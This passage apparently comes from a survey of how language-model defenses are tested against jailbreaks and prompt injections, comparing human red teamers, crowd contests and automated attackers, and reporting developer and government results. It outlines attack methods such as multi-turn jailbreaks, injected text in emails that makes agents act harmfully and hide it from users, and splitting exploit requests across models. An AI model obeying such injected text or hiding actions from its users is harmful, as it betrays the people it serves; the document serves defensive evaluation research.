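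An open-weight agent would solve the problem of access, since anyone can keep a copy. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in *Claudini*, so using an open-weight agent need not make the test weaker at the start. But a frozen agent falls behind real attackers. If a leaderboard instead tested each defense with the newest agent at the time, old and new scores would not be comparable, because older entries would look safer simply for having faced weaker attackers. Its maintainers could use a frozen agent for the ranking and list the best attack by any newer agent separately, much as RobustBench lists AutoAttack's result next to the best known one.

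FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead reports the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. In its July 2026 results, that cost was under $300 for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and as little as $24 in Grok's weakest area. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak that worked across requests for less than about $14,000. A price is easier to interpret than a success rate when the attacker keeps changing, but it needs a date, because a better or cheaper agent can lower it even if the defense stays the same.

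## Do standard tests still need human attackers?

AI agents can now write their own attacks, but people have repeatedly broken language model defenses that withstood automated attacks. If people can still do this, a fully automated test suite will overrate some defenses.

### Human jailbreaks in 2024

An early comparison came from Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench behaviors. For each behavior, up to three experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) worked separately in a chat window for up to 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it.

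The team also ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with HarmBench's default settings. As in AutoAttack, a behavior counted as broken if any of the six succeeded:

| Defense | Six automated attacks together | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Circuit Breakers and LAT looked about equally strong against the automated attacks, but human attackers broke LAT far more often than Circuit Breakers. Combining attacks helped against DERTA, since the best of the six succeeded only 35.0% of the time on its own.

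The comparison doesn't isolate human skill. The red teamers could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn. Programs such as ActorBreaker can now attack over several turns too, so people have lost part of that advantage. But two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the red teamers couldn't see. Li and colleagues also note that human testing cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

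Human attackers' results also depend on their expertise. The team tested another model from which it had tried to remove knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The red teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to recover that knowledge in 30 minutes, so they worked without a time limit and spent 240 hours in total. They still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points.

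### A crowd against one search

Nasr and colleagues held an online contest alongside their automated attacks on twelve defenses. More than 500 people took part, writing prompt injections for AgentDojo scenarios. The contest overlapped with the automated search in 29 scenarios, which paired different defenses with different models:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
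| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

Two other people tried all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the search. The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios.

The 100% combines the attempts of many people on each scenario, which counted as broken if anyone broke it, while the search ran only once. If separate runs were independent and each had a 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would break 97% of them (1 − 0.31³). The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr's team also expects repeated runs to help considerably.

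Other differences favored the search. It could make 800 queries per scenario, and when it attacked a filter, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They also divided their effort unevenly, so even the comparison with individuals is rough.

The prizes and scoring encouraged contestants to keep shortening prompts that already worked. The top seven contestants shared $14,600, and the shortest successful prompt for each challenge won another $200. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used.

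This makes the success rate per submission a poor measure of a defense. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard filter on. The filter probably didn't make the agent easier to hijack, so the difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge, how much practice they had, and how often they resubmitted a working idea.

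The contest's tables also show an attack success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter, which seems to conflict with the claim that people broke every scenario. This is probably because the contest required an attack to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the headline comparison counts only the attacker's task.

### The 2026 prompt injection contest

A larger contest tested models without added filters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, and AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it.

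The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to cause, but could insert text in only one place, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final message. The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each contestant so that people would not choose targets by reputation.

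People broke every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low because they count every failed attempt. Of the 37 behaviors in the main contest, people broke 13 at least once on Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The share of behaviors broken is closer to AutoAttack's measure, and unskilled attempts affect it less. Suppose contestants succeed 50 times in 1,000 attempts, and a beginner then adds 1,000 failed ones. The success rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the number of broken behaviors stays the same. But that number depends on how long the contest lasts. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace on every model, so contestants might well have broken more behaviors in a longer contest.

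The organizers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the others, but none of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Replaying attacks found on a weak model can therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had broken, so one success does not show that an attack is reliable.

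### What developers and government testers report

Developers and official testers have no common suite, so they publish several kinds of result. One is the chance that an attacker succeeds within k attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests because they worked on many models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
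|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. The attacks are stored, and Anthropic leaves out models that took part in the contests because attacks tailored to those models would put them at a disadvantage. Safety filters also passed 23% of the requests to Fable 5.1 on to an older model, so the results are for a whole system.

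The number of attack attempts varies between reports. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 attempts on that model, while VentureBeat gives results for up to 200 on Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. In a coding environment it stayed at zero, so a single figure would hide how much the success rate depends on both the number of attempts and the environment.

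Developers also use automated attackers that adjust to the target. In one of Anthropic's tests, a language model imitates a human red teamer who wants help with a cyberattack. It can make up to 400 calls to the target, sees when a filter blocks it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program then checks whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

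OpenAI similarly tested GPT-6 Astra with both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows progress between two OpenAI models, but nobody can compare the results with Anthropic's because the companies use different tests.

Government testers often measure expert time instead. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

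Like FAR.AI's cost estimates, the number of hours experts need to break a system can distinguish between systems even when all of them eventually fail. The increase is also good evidence of progress, because the testers probably became more skilled over the same period. But the figure depends on the testers' access. When the institute tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI provided prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. Testers can achieve much more in an hour with that access than in an hour at an ordinary chat window.

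Companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. A bounty needs a clear definition of success in advance, or people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded even when they agree about what the model wrote.

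Anthropic now rates jailbreaks on four scales: how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how much human effort they take to use, and how easily an attacker could discover them. These ratings capture more than a success rate does, but they depend more on judgment.

A long run of failed attacks is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026) discusses an informal public challenge in which about 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, but warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

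### Automated attackers in 2026

Automated attackers have caught up with many human ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 1,674 people who made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, people who can program an attack may also be better attackers in general, so the gap may not come entirely from automation. The automated attacks also involved people, who wrote or chose the programs.

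More recently, OpenAI used intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks and strengthened GPT-5.6's safeguards against them. Finding such jailbreaks had been a task for experts.

The tests of Fable 5.1 suggest that human attackers are still useful. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which learned partly from contest attacks, got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. On a separate set of programs with known flaws, it never obtained a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw.

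Red teamers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on other exploit tasks and also never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, they got one by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model for crucial steps. Anthropic's policy allows many of those requests, so whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the test covers one model or everything an attacker can use.

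The tasks were different, so these results don't show that the people were stronger than Shade. None of these comparisons gives human experts and a current AI agent the same targets, time and information. The evidence suggests that good automated attackers now outperform many individuals, but developers can't yet assume that automated attackers will find everything a group of experts would.

### Contests as a standard test

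Contests bring in many people with different ideas and can be good value. The 2026 contest paid less than five dollars in prizes per successful attack, not counting the organizers' work or the cost of running the models. But developers can't hold a three-week contest after every change to a defense.

No one can repeat a contest exactly, either, because people learn from earlier rounds and a few experts can have a large effect on the results. In the 2026 contest, the organizers found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of them each came from a single person. If one of those people had not taken part, some models might have looked safer.

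Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new contests every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. That keeps the test relevant but makes results hard to compare over time. If success rates fall, the models may be stronger, the scenarios harder or the contestants less skilled. Including a few old models and scenarios in every round would help separate these causes, although contestants may already know how to break them.

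A contest is therefore better at finding new attacks than at ranking defenses tested months apart. Organizers can then add those attacks to an automated suite, as Gray Swan does.

### Human success as a warning flag

Human attackers could check the automated test, much as Square Attack checks the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. In a language model test suite, they could try a sample of the requests on which the automated attacks failed. The suite would flag the defense if they succeeded on more than a set share of that sample.

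Such a flag would have worked in 2024. In Li's tests, people broke Circuit Breakers on at least 43% of the 240 behaviors where all six programs had failed. The minimum was 65% for LAT and 20% for DERTA. In Nasr's contest, the search missed 31% of scenarios, and people broke all of them.

RobustBench's flag singled out one unusual classifier in 2021, but given these figures, a human flag with a similarly low threshold might mark almost every language model defense. Publishing the share of leftover requests that people broke, along with the time they spent, would be more informative.

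Testers would also need to investigate the cause of a flag. When Square Attack succeeds where the other attacks fail, it suggests that they malfunctioned, because it works under the same threat model with less access. If people succeed through conversation where the programs could send only one message, the programs may be working properly under too narrow a threat model. Testers should therefore first give people the same access and number of turns as the programs, then relax those limits in a separate test.

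The check need not take very long. If people fail on all 60 of a random sample of leftover requests, similar people with the same time per request would probably break fewer than 5% of the rest (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). At 30 minutes per request, this would take one person 30 hours, less than half the time Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1.
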